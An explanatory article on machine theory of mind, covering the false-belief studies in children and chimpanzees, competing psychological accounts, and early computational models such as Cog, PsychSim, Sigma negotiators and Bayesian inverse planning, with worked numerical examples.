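# Machine Theory of Mind: Early Proposals for Learning Systems That Model Other Minds

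## What is theory of mind, and why would a machine need it?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to use these mental states to explain and predict their behaviour. An onlooker can only infer such states. Philosophers and psychologists also use the terms mindreading, mentalizing and folk psychology to mean roughly the same thing. Machine theory of mind is the corresponding ability in an artificial system, called the observer, which may model people or other artificial systems.

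The term "theory of mind" comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly, only inferred, and because people can use these inferences to predict behaviour.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched 30-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas he could not reach. In one tape, the bananas hung from the ceiling; in another, they lay outside the bars with a box in the way. The trainer froze the tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, one showing a solution, and left the room to avoid giving the answer away. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. She made all three errors on one problem, in which the man had to take heavy cement blocks off a box before he could move it.

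Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah believed the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They conceded that the experiment did not rule out a simpler explanation, that Sarah had met similar problems before and chose the picture that completed a familiar sequence. A follow-up gave evidence against another explanation, that she merely imagined what she would do in the cage herself. She chose the picture of a success eight times out of eight when the man on the tape was her favourite trainer, but twice out of eight when he was someone she showed no affection for. The other six times she picked failures, such as the man falling over the box.

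### Beliefs, desires and intentions

*From Psychology and Neuroscience to AI* (Cuzzolin and Morelli, 2026) gives the example "Luca believes that there is no more food in the pantry". The content of Luca's mental state is a possible state of the world, the empty pantry, and his attitude to that content is belief. The same content can go with other attitudes. If Luca were on a diet, he might desire that the pantry be empty, or he might intend it and throw the food away. An observer that records only the content cannot tell these cases apart, although they lead to quite different behaviour.

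Cuzzolin and Morelli sort mental states into three main classes. A belief is anything a person takes to be true of the world, other people or themselves. A desire is a goal or something the person wants to obtain. An intention is what the person has decided to do, based on their beliefs and desires, and it leads to action. Emotions fit this scheme less neatly, and some designers later argued that a machine also needs to handle "hot" cognition, meaning thinking influenced by emotion.

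Predicting what someone will do requires considering their beliefs and desires together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), Steve wants a banana, believes there are none left at home and believes the local grocery store has some. Anyone who knows this can explain why Steve has just left the house, predict where he is heading and arrange to meet him there. If Steve had wanted a banana but believed there were some in the kitchen, he would have gone there instead. Inferring beliefs and desires from actions is harder, because a neighbour who sees Steve walk to the store cannot tell from that alone whether he wants a banana or a pint of milk.

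Attributions also come in orders. "Steve wants a banana" is a first-order attribution because it concerns one person's state of mind about the world. A second-order attribution, such as "Mary thinks that Steve wants a banana", concerns what one person thinks or feels about another's thoughts or feelings. Further layers give third-order attributions and so on, but people soon find these hard to follow. Premack and Woodruff say people become uncomfortable at about four steps. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022) likewise note in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* that adults struggle with the higher orders.

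### The Sally-Anne test

A test of theory of mind has to distinguish what somebody believes from what is true. If Sally's belief about where her marble is happens to be true, a child can predict where she will look by saying where the marble is, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the child has considered Sally's mind. The test therefore has to give Sally a false belief, so that where she will look differs from where the marble is.

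In the best-known version, a child watches two puppets, Sally and Anne. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. A child who answers "in the basket" has used Sally's out-of-date belief, while one who answers "in the box" has used the real location, which Sally doesn't know.

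Wimmer and Perner devised the procedure in 1983 with two stories of this kind. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. Forgetting does not account for the failures, since 4–6-year-olds who answered wrongly still remembered where the object had started about 80% of the time.

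*Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used the puppet play to test a hypothesis about autism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, 85% of typically developing four-year-olds and 86% of children with Down syndrome passed, but only 20% of the children with autism did. The children with Down syndrome had an average IQ of 64, well below the autistic group's 82, so general intelligence could hardly explain the gap.

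Later experimenters ran dozens of variants, and some found 3-year-olds who passed under easier conditions. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies to reconcile the conflicting results, and the usual estimate is now that children begin to pass the spoken versions at around four. They begin to understand desires and intentions much earlier, at 14 to 18 months according to Langley and colleagues. This fits Premack and Woodruff's 1978 guess that inferences about motives would come before inferences about knowledge.

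Passing a false-belief test may not show that a child understands false beliefs. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs Until Age 6 or 7* describes experiments which suggest that 4- and 5-year-olds assume that someone who cannot see a thing does not know about it, and that someone who does not know will get it wrong. With two containers, this shortcut gives the correct answer because there is only one wrong container. When the experimenters added a third container, the children guessed between the two empty ones. They understood that the character was ignorant but had not worked out what the character believed. The same concern applies to machines, for which researchers later built versions of the test.

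### The children and the ice cream van

The practical case for giving machines this ability is clearest on a street. *Knowing me, knowing you* (Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical scene in which a self-driving car approaches a group of children walking along the pavement towards school. The children spot an ice cream van across the road and dart over to it.

A system that predicts people's paths from their past motion can't foresee this turn, because until then the children move exactly like children who will carry on to school. Their desires have changed, and anyone who knows what an ice cream van means to a child can see why. Human drivers in Britain learn to make this inference from Rule 206 of the Highway Code, where the advice to pass parked ice cream vans slowly is based on a claim about children's minds, that "children are more interested in ice cream than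 traffic".

Even when someone is standing still, people can predict what they will do from the type of person and the surroundings. Cuzzolin and colleagues gave the example of an elderly person standing in a hallway, who will probably take the lift rather than the stairs. They hoped for benefits in healthcare, for example in machines that deal with patients who have dementia or depression. They also pointed out that an observer with a theory of mind could explain a person's behaviour as well as predict it.

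### How people might do it, and what an engineer could copy

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people manage all this, and their main accounts suggest rather different machines.

Theory-theory is the view that people understand one another by using a theory, meaning general knowledge about how beliefs, desires and actions are related. In its best-known form, children build this theory much as scientists do, by making predictions and revising the theory when the predictions fail. On this view, a child passes the Sally-Anne test at four because they have replaced a poorer theory with a better one, in which beliefs can misrepresent the world. An engineer who followed this account would give the car explicit knowledge about people ("children want ice cream", "people who want something go to where they believe it is"), a way to reason with it, and perhaps a way to correct it. Cuzzolin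 and Morelli object that a person would need to store an enormous number of theories to cover every kind of individual they might meet. This objection seems weaker if the theory consists of a few general principles than if each type of person requires a separate theory.

Simulation theory is the view that people use their own minds as a model of someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with chess. To guess an opponent's next move, a player pretends to have the opponent's beliefs and goals, feeds these into the decision-making process they use to pick their own moves, and attributes the result to the opponent. The process runs "offline", cut off from action, so the player does not move the other side's piece. This saves storage because the player needs only the ability to make decisions, not a theory of how they work. A machine that worked this way would reuse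 its own planner. To predict what someone on the pavement who wants ice cream will do, the car would run its planner as if it were in that person's position and had the same goal.

However, simulation works only to the extent that the two decision-makers are alike. A planner built to avoid collisions, if given a child's desire for ice cream, would find a safe gap in the traffic and cross there, which the children in the example do not do. People can make the same mistake when they simulate others, but they at least start with a human mind, while an engineer would have to build that similarity into the machine.

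Modular theories add that evolution has equipped the brain with a specialised mechanism for reading minds, which matures in early childhood much as other organs do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this view as a branch of theory-theory, but Cuzzolin and Morelli list it as a separate approach. The psychologist Alan Leslie described one such mechanism in some detail. It takes in other people's behaviour and produces descriptions with four slots: an agent, an attitude, the thing in the world that the attitude is about, and the content. For the puppet play, the description would be that Sally (agent) believes (attitude) of her marble (thing) that it is in the basket (content).

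Leslie had to explain why three-year-olds fail the test if the mechanism already works by age two. Leslie suggested that the mechanism treats other people's beliefs as matching reality by default, and that a separate process, which matures later, must suppress this default. A software version would have one component dedicated to mental states, with a fixed output format, and a second component that can overrule the first guess. The designer would build in most of the structure and leave less to learning.

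None of these designs excludes the others, and there are signs of a consensus that people both theorise and simulate.

### Agents, rewards and networks

Engineers would call the car an agent, an entity that tries to reach goals on its own, and each of the children is one too. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action. A cautious car's policy might include braking whenever a pedestrian comes within a metre of the kerb. A reward is a number that scores how things have gone, such as a small positive number for every hundred metres of progress and a huge negative one for a collision. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trying actions, receiving rewards or penalties, and shifting towards the actions that have brought higher rewards, so nobody has to write the policy by hand.

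Partial observability means that an agent perceives only part of its situation. A parked lorry may hide the van from the car, or from the children. Partial observability also leads to false beliefs, as when Sally looks for the marble in the wrong place because she did not see Anne move it. The children's desires and beliefs are also hidden from the car, and a better camera would not reveal them.

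A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a video image, and passes them through layers of simple operations to produce other numbers, such as the probability that a child will step off the kerb in the next two seconds. During training, a procedure compares the output with what happened and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. Deep learning means using neural networks with many layers.

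Such a network may condense its input into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. After observing a pedestrian for a minute, it might summarise that person in eight numbers and use them to predict the person's next step. Pedestrians who behave alike would have similar numbers. The designer does not usually decide what each number represents. One might track how much the person wants to cross the road, but it might equally track walking speed or something that has no name.

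### Does prediction need mental states?

Cuzzolin and colleagues consider the objection that a machine need not represent mental states, and reject it, at least for self-driving cars. According to the objection, a network given enough video of streets with ice cream vans could learn that children near a van often run into the road, and the car could slow down without representing any desire. In reply, they cite reviews which found that models going straight from observations to actions fall short.

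Somebody who favours mental states can also reply by varying the scene. Suppose the children already have ice creams, or a hedge hides the van from them but not from the car. An observer that represents what the children want and what they have seen can handle both cases with the knowledge it already has, whereas a learned association between vans and running children will raise a false alarm. The sceptic can answer that the system needs more video covering such cases. It is hard to determine by reasoning alone how much more it would need, or whether new variations would ever run out.

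Psychologists have had the same argument about infants and apes. In tests that record spontaneous reactions instead of asking questions, 15-month-old infants seem to expect people to act on false beliefs. Ruffman and Perner replied that the infants might only be following a behavioural rule that people look for objects where they last saw them. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk suggest that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already generalise about behaviour, and that humans later gained a second system that describes the same behaviour in terms of mental states. If so, the older system alone could produce much of what looks like mindreading.

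One way to challenge the sceptic is to find a case in which visible behaviour gives no clue. Discover Wildlife reports an experiment in which great apes watched an actor behind a barrier. Apes that had learned first-hand that the barrier was see-through expected the actor to behave as though he had seen through it. They seem to have used their own experience to work out what he could see. A rule about how people behave does not easily explain that result, although a sceptic could always propose a more complicated rule.

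## How did the first systems represent another agent's mind?

Before deep learning, engineers who wanted a machine to model other agents had to decide themselves what information it should store about them and how it should update that information. Some started with what a robot can see, others wrote out beliefs and desires as rules, and a few let the machine learn its model from the other agent's behaviour.

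### A robot that looked for faces and living things

In *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*, Brian Scassellati of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to build theory of mind in the order that children seem to acquire it, a plan taken from the psychologists Leslie and Baron-Cohen. In Leslie's model, infants have one mechanism for objects that obey mechanical forces. At around six months they begin to see actions as aimed at goals, and between about 18 months and four years they come to understand beliefs.

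Baron-Cohen's model has four parts, with inputs specified more exactly. An intentionality detector identifies things that move by themselves and produces descriptions such as "he wants the food". An eye-direction detector finds eye-like shapes and detects whether they are directed at the observer. A shared-attention mechanism combines such descriptions into longer ones, such as "John sees that I see the girl". A theory-of-mind mechanism can store "John thinks Elvis is alive" even if the observer knows that Elvis is dead.

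Scassellati's robot, Cog, had a torso, two arms and a head with four cameras. Thirty times a second, its software scored every part of the image for strong colour, movement and skin tone. It added up the weighted scores and lowered the total for places Cog had just looked at, so that its gaze moved on. Cog then turned its eyes to the highest-scoring spot. Raising the weight on skin tone made Cog more likely to look at faces.

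To check whether a spot contained a face, the program compared the average brightness of regions in 23 pairs, such as the left forehead and the left temple, drawn from 16 regions in all. A pair matched if the first region was more than 1.1 times as bright as the second, and the more pairs matched, the more likely the spot contained a face. Cog then pointed its narrow-angle cameras at the face to get a sharp picture of the eyes. This covered the first job of Baron-Cohen's eye-direction detector, finding eyes, and part of its other jobs. Scassellati was still working on software to tell living things from objects by their movement, and its simple rule would have classed a tree swaying in the wind as alive.

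A year later, more of the plan was running. *Foundations for a Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (Scassellati, 2001) describes a program that tested each moving object's path against a few simple physical laws, such as those governing collisions and energy, and compares the program's judgments with people's judgments of the same displays. Cog could also estimate which way a head was facing and recognise two simple kinds of intent, attraction and repulsion, from how one thing moved relative to another. In one demonstration, Cog copied a person's wave with its own arm. It could restrict its copying to movements it had classed as animate.

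Cog did not represent beliefs. The thesis lists attributing beliefs and knowledge among future extensions, so the robot could not have represented where Sally thinks her marble is.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions as rules

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) models start with the mental states that Cog lacked and leave perception aside. They refine a pattern that goes back to Aristotle, in which a desire and a belief about how to fulfil it lead straight to action, by putting an intention in between. Bosse, Memon and Treur, in *Modelling Animal Behaviour Based on Interpretation of Another Animal’s Behaviour*, write this as two rules, where ∧ means "and":

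desire(D) ∧ belief(B1) → intention(P)

intention(P) ∧ belief(B2) → performs(P)

Belief B1 is a reason to choose action P, and belief B2 is that there is an opportunity to carry it out. The standard model has no general rule for where desires come from, so the designer has to write one for each application.

Their example is a predator and its prey. If the predator believes that the prey is alone, it desires to eat the prey. If it also believes that the prey is weak, because the prey shows no aggression, it intends to kill the prey. It acts on this intention if it believes that the prey is slow. In the first simulation, the predator observes at step 1 that the prey is alone, unaggressive and slow. It forms the beliefs at step 2, the desire at step 3 and the intention at step 4, and kills the prey at step 5.

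The second simulation gives the prey a theory of mind. Its beliefs, desires and intentions follow the same kind of rules, but some of them are about the predator's. The prey believes that killing depends on the predator's intention to kill, which depends in turn on the predator not believing that the prey is aggressive. The prey starts with one desire, that the predator should not kill it, and works backwards. If it desires that X should not happen and believes that X depends on Y, it comes to desire that Y should not happen either. If it believes that X depends on the absence of Y, it comes to desire Y.

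These rules produce a chain of desires when applied to the predator. The prey does not want to be killed, so it wants the predator not to intend to kill it. It therefore wants the predator to believe that the prey is aggressive, and so wants the predator to see some aggression. The prey has this last desire by step 3 and intends to act aggressively by step 4. The predator observes the aggression at step 8 and does not attack. The prey also calls other animals and runs, although any one of these measures would have been enough.

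Bosse and colleagues note that the two runs are not quite comparable, because the second leaves out the opening observations that set off the attack in the first. If those had been included, the predator would have killed the prey before it could act. They proposed to fix this by adjusting the delays between steps.

A more basic limitation is that the designers wrote both minds. The prey's beliefs about the predator are correct because they copy the predator's actual rules, not because the prey learned them by watching predators. If the predator attacked groups, the prey would still call for company, and it would have no way to discover the mistake. The prey also does not deceive the predator, because it really does become aggressive, fast and surrounded by other animals, as the predator comes to believe. A companion paper, *A Two-Level BDI-Agent Model for Theory of Mind* (2007), applied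 the approach to social manipulation.

### PsychSim and the school bully

Rules of this kind either apply or they don't, which makes it awkward to model a bully who has to weigh power against applause and likes both. PsychSim, a program for simulating social situations, uses numbers instead. In *PsychSim*, Pynadath and Marsella (2005) call its agents decision-theoretic, meaning that each one chooses the action with the highest expected utility, a score for how well the likely results serve its goals. An earlier paper with the same main title, by Marsella, Pynadath and Read, works through a case of school bullying with four agents: a bully, a victim, a group of onlookers and a teacher.

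The state of the classroom is a list of numbers, such as how powerful the bully is and how far the onlookers support the victim. An agent's goals are a matching list of weights. The bully has positive weights on his own power and on the onlookers' laughter at the victim, and negative weights on the power of the victim and the teacher. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the bully's satisfaction with a state. If g stands for the weights and s₁, s₂ and so on for the states he expects after action a, the value of the action is

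V(a) = g·s₁ + g·s₂ + … + g·sₙ

where n is how many steps ahead he looks. To know which states to expect, he has to predict what everyone else will do, and for that each agent carries a model of every other agent, complete with goals, beliefs and a way of choosing actions. The models can be nested, so that the teacher may believe that the bully believes the teacher to be weak. They can also be wrong.

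Two simplifications keep the nesting manageable. The designer sets up an agent's models of the others by picking from ready-made types, such as a selfish agent that mostly wants wealth or a dominance-seeking one that wants more power than its rivals. The agents also assume that others hardly look ahead, although every agent looks ahead when making its own choices. Marsella and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since people reason less deeply about others than about themselves, and it saves a great deal of computation.

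Agents revise their beliefs when they observe an action or receive a message. Suppose the teacher tells the bully that the principal will punish violence. The bully's program reruns the history of the class twice, once as if the message were true and once as if it were false, and checks which version better explains what everyone did. It also works out which version would give the bully a better future, which gives the agents a tendency to wishful thinking. The program then computes a weighted sum of these two results, what the teacher stands to gain from being believed, how far the bully trusts the teacher and how much support he feels for the teacher. It uses this sum to decide whether the bully accepts the message.

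Marsella and colleagues then varied the bully's goals and the teacher's threats. When the bully cared equally about power and popularity, a threat to punish him did not stop him, because he expected his classmates' approval to outweigh the punishment. A threat to punish the whole class did stop him, because he expected violence to make him unpopular. When the bully cared mainly about power, even the threat to the whole class failed.

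In an invented example, an attack gains the bully 3 points of power, punishment loses him 2, and his classmates' reaction adds 2 if they laugh or subtracts 2 if they resent him. With equal weights, if only he is punished, his classmates laugh and the total is 3 − 2 + 2 = 3, so he attacks. If the whole class is punished, they resent him and the total is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so he holds back. A bully who gives no weight to popularity attacks in both cases, because his total is always 3 − 2 = 1.

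The difference between the first two cases comes from the bully's model of the onlookers. If he had no expectations about their reaction, he could distinguish the two threats only by his own punishment. The simulation is not evidence that real bullies reason like this, because the modellers chose the goals and the types, but a user can trace an outcome back to one assumption and change it. For instance, PsychSim can represent a child who sees hostility everywhere as an agent that readily concludes that others want to hurt it. In *Modeling Appraisal in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Si, Marsella and Pynadath derive emotional evaluations of events from the same sort of decision-making.

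### Copying another robot's controller

In *Towards a “Theory of Mind” in Simulated Robots* (2009), Kim and Lipson asked whether one robot, the observer, could build a model of another, the actor, purely by watching it move. The actor was a simulated wheeled robot with two light sensors and a small neural network that turned their readings into speed and steering. It had learned to approach a light along a curve. The observer saw the actor's path but had no access to its network.

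The observer's model of the actor was another neural network, which it found by a process that imitates evolution. It started with 20 networks with random weights. In each generation, it made a slightly altered copy of every network, then kept the 20 of the 40 whose simulated paths came closest to the actor's real path. This continued for up to 30,000 generations.

Many different networks can fit one path, so the observer also ran experiments to rule some out. It looked for a position of the light for which its best candidates predicted very different paths, moved the light there and watched what the actor did. After eleven paths, the candidates in one simulator moved much like the actor, although their weights differed from those of the actor's controller.

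Kim and Lipson tested the model by having the observer place the light to lure the actor into a trap, and repeated the test with the trap in 100 positions. They compared the results with those of a strategy that assumed the actor would drive straight to the light. In the first simulator, the actor missed the trap by an average of 5.93 units under the straight-line assumption, 3.87 when the observer used its best single network, and 1.10 when it used its five best networks together.

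The other results are mixed, although the paper describes the error as substantially lower in every case. When the actor could sense the trap and had learned to avoid it, the single network did no better than the straight-line guess (18.29 against 18.21), while the five together reduced the error to 11.97. In a second simulator, the single network's error was 0.89, far below the guess's 10.75, but the five together did much worse than the guess, at 29.08. In each setting one version beat the guess, but not always the same one, so an observer would need some way to know in advance which to trust.

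A follow-up, *Towards a Simple Robotic Theory of Mind* (Kim and Lipson), added physical robots and a contest between prey and predator. The observer still had an easier task than a human observer would. According to Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021), in *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, it received the actor's path directly and did not have to learn the actor's goal.

### Learning what a negotiator wants

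The other early system that learned dealt with desires. It was built in Sigma, a cognitive architecture, meaning a fixed framework meant to support many mental abilities. Sigma combines if-then rules with probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Theory of Mind in the Sigma Cognitive Architecture*, Pynadath, Rosenbloom and Marsella (2014) had two Sigma agents, A and B, bargain over two apples and two oranges. The agents took turns either making an offer about one kind of fruit or accepting the proposed division. A's reward grew with the amount of fruit it got.

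B came in two versions. The cooperative B's goal was for A to have everything, while the competitive B's goal was to have both apples, though it would give up the oranges. Both versions made their best move 90% of the time and a worse one otherwise.

Agent A learned through reinforcement. For each division on the table and each possible move, it kept a Q value, an estimate of the reward that would eventually follow. When a deal ended the bargaining, A used the reward to adjust its estimates for the moves that had led to the deal. After 1,000 cycles with the cooperative B, accepting all four pieces of fruit had a Q value of 9.49, while accepting none had 4.88.

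Pynadath and colleagues gave A four ways to deal with B's turns:

- A has no model of B and treats its moves as part of the environment, like the weather.
- A learns how often B makes each move in each situation, and gives unusual moves less influence on its estimates.
- A knows two reward functions that B might have. It works out how B would act under each and shifts its belief towards the one that better explains B's moves.
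- A works out B's reward function from B's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The offers B accepts are especially informative, because no later rewards can explain why B took them.

The last three modeled B with varying success. The learned move frequencies ranked B's best move first in every situation, but gave it a probability of only 0.41 to 0.70 instead of 0.90. Given two candidate reward functions, A ended up assigning the wrong one a probability below 0.1%. Inverse reinforcement learning correctly identified the division each version of B liked best.

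All this knowledge hardly improved A's results. The table gives Pynadath and colleagues' figures for the computing time per cycle and A's average reward, including its reward in a test where B switched from one version to the other after 1,000 cycles.

| What A learns about B | Cooperative B | After B turns competitive | Competitive B | After B turns cooperative | Time per cycle (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
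| Nothing | 7.11 | 5.82 | 5.88 | 7.00 | 306 |
| How often B makes each move | 7.13 | 5.80 | 5.88 | 6.96 | 309 |
| Which of two reward functions B has | 7.12 | 5.85 | 5.83 | 7.08 | 1,343 |
| B's reward function, from its behaviour | 7.17 | 5.82 | 5.85 | 6.99 | 560 |

The agent with two candidate reward functions adapted slightly better when B changed, but it used more than four times as much computation as having no model. Pynadath and colleagues found the similar scores a bit surprising and attributed them to B's simplicity. B responded only to the current offer, not to what A might be planning, so A could learn good replies by trial and error without considering what B wanted. The experiment gives some support to the sceptic about mental states, at least when the other agent follows fixed habits. It doesn't show what would happen if B were also learning.

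### Did the early systems fail to learn?

Cuzzolin and colleagues later criticized this work, writing that most earlier models could not keep learning from experience, often took other agents' mental states as given and reasoned only in propositional logic. Cuzzolin and Morelli repeated the criticism in 2026, shortly after a survey that covers Scassellati's robot, the model by Bosse and colleagues, PsychSim, Kim and Lipson's robots and the Sigma agents. The criticism fits some of these five systems better than others, though a single exception does not refute a claim about "most" models.

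The charge that these systems relied on propositional logic is the least accurate. Propositional logic joins whole statements, each true or false, with words like "and" and "not". Of the five systems, only the predator and prey come close to reasoning this way, and even their statements can contain other statements, as when the prey believes that killing depends on an intention. PsychSim calculates with weighted numbers, Sigma mixes rules with probabilities, Kim and Lipson's observer uses neural networks, and Cog processed images. BDI agents aren't confined to propositional logic either. *A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents* (2014) describes a virtual character that uses modal logic in practice job interviews. Modal logic can express that somebody believes a statement as well as that the statement is true.

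Marsella and colleagues had already made a better objection to logical models in 2004. Several beliefs may be consistent with what an agent has seen, and logic alone cannot determine which is most likely. A model can rank them by assigning each a number, and the Bayesian models that other researchers were developing used probabilities.

The charge that designers fixed the mental states in advance is true of the predator and prey, and of a virtual character by Bringsjord and colleagues that could pass a false-belief test. Kim and Lipson report that the character's makers had given it the statement that people know what they see and don't know what they don't see. The charge is only partly true of PsychSim, where a designer writes the types but an agent can switch between them as evidence comes in. Much the same is true of the Sigma agent with two candidate reward functions, but the Sigma agent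 that used inverse reinforcement learning had no list of candidates to choose from.

The complaint about learning is wrong about Kim and Lipson's observer and about Sigma. *Evolution of Social Representation in Neural Networks* (Arnold, Suzuki and Arita, 2013) describes another exception, a population of neural networks that evolved the ability to predict what others would do in new circumstances. The prey learns nothing, and Cog learned some of its skills, such as how to move its eyes to a target, but not its rules about minds. PsychSim's agents revise their beliefs during a run, and the program can adjust an agent's settings until the agent behaves as the user specifies, but neither process gives an agent a new kind of goal to attribute to others.

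Cuzzolin and colleagues also wanted systems that update their own learning rules. Hardly any of these early systems did. Kim and Lipson's method comes close in one respect, because the size of the random changes to each weight evolved along with the weights.

The two systems that learned the most about another agent did not represent that agent's beliefs. Kim and Lipson's observer learned a list of weights, none of which represented anything the actor believed. In Sigma, agent A learned what agent B wanted, but both could see every offer in their game, so B never had a false belief for A to detect. PsychSim could represent a bully who wrongly thinks the teacher is weak, but only because a designer had given its agents the idea that people have beliefs about power.

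## Can beliefs and desires be worked out by assuming people act rationally?

Inferring beliefs as well as desires is harder than the problem the Sigma negotiators faced, because a strong desire can make up for a weak belief. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. Harold may want a book and wrongly believe that the library is open. Or he may be almost certain that it is closed but need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and be heading for the drop box.

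Baker and colleagues narrow down the possible explanations of people's actions by assuming that people act more or less rationally. Given their beliefs, people choose actions that should get them what they want without wasted effort. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) treats this assumption as what makes the inference possible, since otherwise infinitely many explanations would fit. The observer needs a planner, a procedure that turns beliefs and desires into actions. It runs the planner on many combinations of beliefs and desires and checks which would have led to the actions it saw. This is called inverse planning, a name that Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had already used in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Earlier models of this kind assumed that the actor knew everything about the scene, so they could not represent false beliefs.

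The approach combines elements of both main accounts of human mindreading. It relies on a general principle about people, as in theory-theory, but the observer applies that principle by simulating someone's decision, as in simulation theory.

### The student and the food trucks

A student leaves his office to look for lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, while a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats at the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although it never appears in the scene.

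The model draws the same conclusion from three rules. The first describes how the student's beliefs change when he sees something:

b_new(y) ∝ P(o | y) × b_old(y)

Here y is one possible arrangement of the trucks, b(y) is the probability the student assigns to it, and o is what he sees. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the model multiplies the two terms for every arrangement and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

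The second is the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

Q(a), the value of action a, is the enjoyment the student can expect from it given his beliefs, minus a small penalty for each step he walks. β determines how strictly he follows these values. At β = 0 he acts at random, and at a very high β he always takes the best action.

The third is Bayes' rule, which runs the first two backwards:

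P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the observer thought each combination was before the student moved. The other two rules supply the term before it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The student gets 10 points from his favourite food and 2 from food he dislikes. If his favourite is Mexican or Lebanese, Korean food is his second choice and gives him 6. The Korean truck is right outside the office, so he loses no points by walking there. He loses 2 points by going round the building to look and 2 more by coming back. He gives either the Mexican or the Lebanese truck an 80% chance of being in the far spot, the other truck 10%, and an empty space 10%. The three possible favourites and two possible expectations make six combinations, which the observer initially treats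 as equally likely.

Suppose he likes Mexican food best and expects the Mexican truck. Eating Korean food at once is worth 6 points. If he goes to look, he has a 0.8 chance of getting 10 points, and otherwise he walks back and gets 6 − 2 = 4. Looking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 2 = 6.8. With β = 1, the softmax rule gives him a 69% chance of going to look. If he likes Mexican food best but expects the Lebanese truck, looking is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 2.6, and the chance drops to 3%.

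Behind the building he sees the Lebanese truck. He could see it only if it was there, so the first rule raises the probability he gives to its being there to 100%, whatever he expected before. If he prefers Mexican food, staying is now worth 2 points and going back is worth 4, so he will probably go back. If he prefers Lebanese food, staying is worth 10 points and going back is worth 4, so he will almost certainly stay.

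| Favourite | Expects to find | Chance of going to look | Chance of turning back | Observer's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.69 | 0.88 | 90% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.03 | 0.88 | 4% |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.03 | 0.002 | under 0.1% |
| Korean | Mexican | 0.02 | 0.998 | 3% |
| Korean | Lebanese | 0.02 | 0.998 | 3% |

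To get the last column, the observer multiplies the two chances in each row and divides by the sum of all six products. When the student has gone round the building but not yet turned back, the first and third rows are tied at 47%. His return breaks the tie, and the observer infers that he wants something absent and had a false belief about where it was. If β were 0, every row would stay at one in six, because random movements carry no information about the student's mind.

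The model does not represent the student's disappointment, though other researchers later applied Bayesian inference to emotions as well. A program described in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) also infers that Mexican food is his favourite.

### How closely the model matches people

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations of the student. They rated how much he liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before he set off. The animations varied the buildings, the starting point, the path and whether there was a second truck.

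The second experiment reversed the task. The 176 participants knew what the actor liked and had to work out where three food carts stood. He preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scenario, he sees the north cart, walks west until he sees the cart there, and returns to eat at the north one. Participants overwhelmingly judged that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghan cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. He would not have walked away from an open Afghan cart in the north, and if he had not found the Afghan cart in the west, he would have gone on to look in the east.

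Baker and colleagues also tested three simpler models. In one, the actor always knows where every truck is. In another, walking takes him no effort. The third, a cue-based model, bases its ratings directly on visible cues, such as movement towards a truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and people's average judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
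|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cue-based | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best on desires and on the carts, but the cue-based model matched it on beliefs. Baker and colleagues point out that the cue-based model's predictions fell into two clumps and missed the gradations in people's answers. They also had to fit it separately to each experiment, with 10 adjustable weights in the first and 48 in the second.

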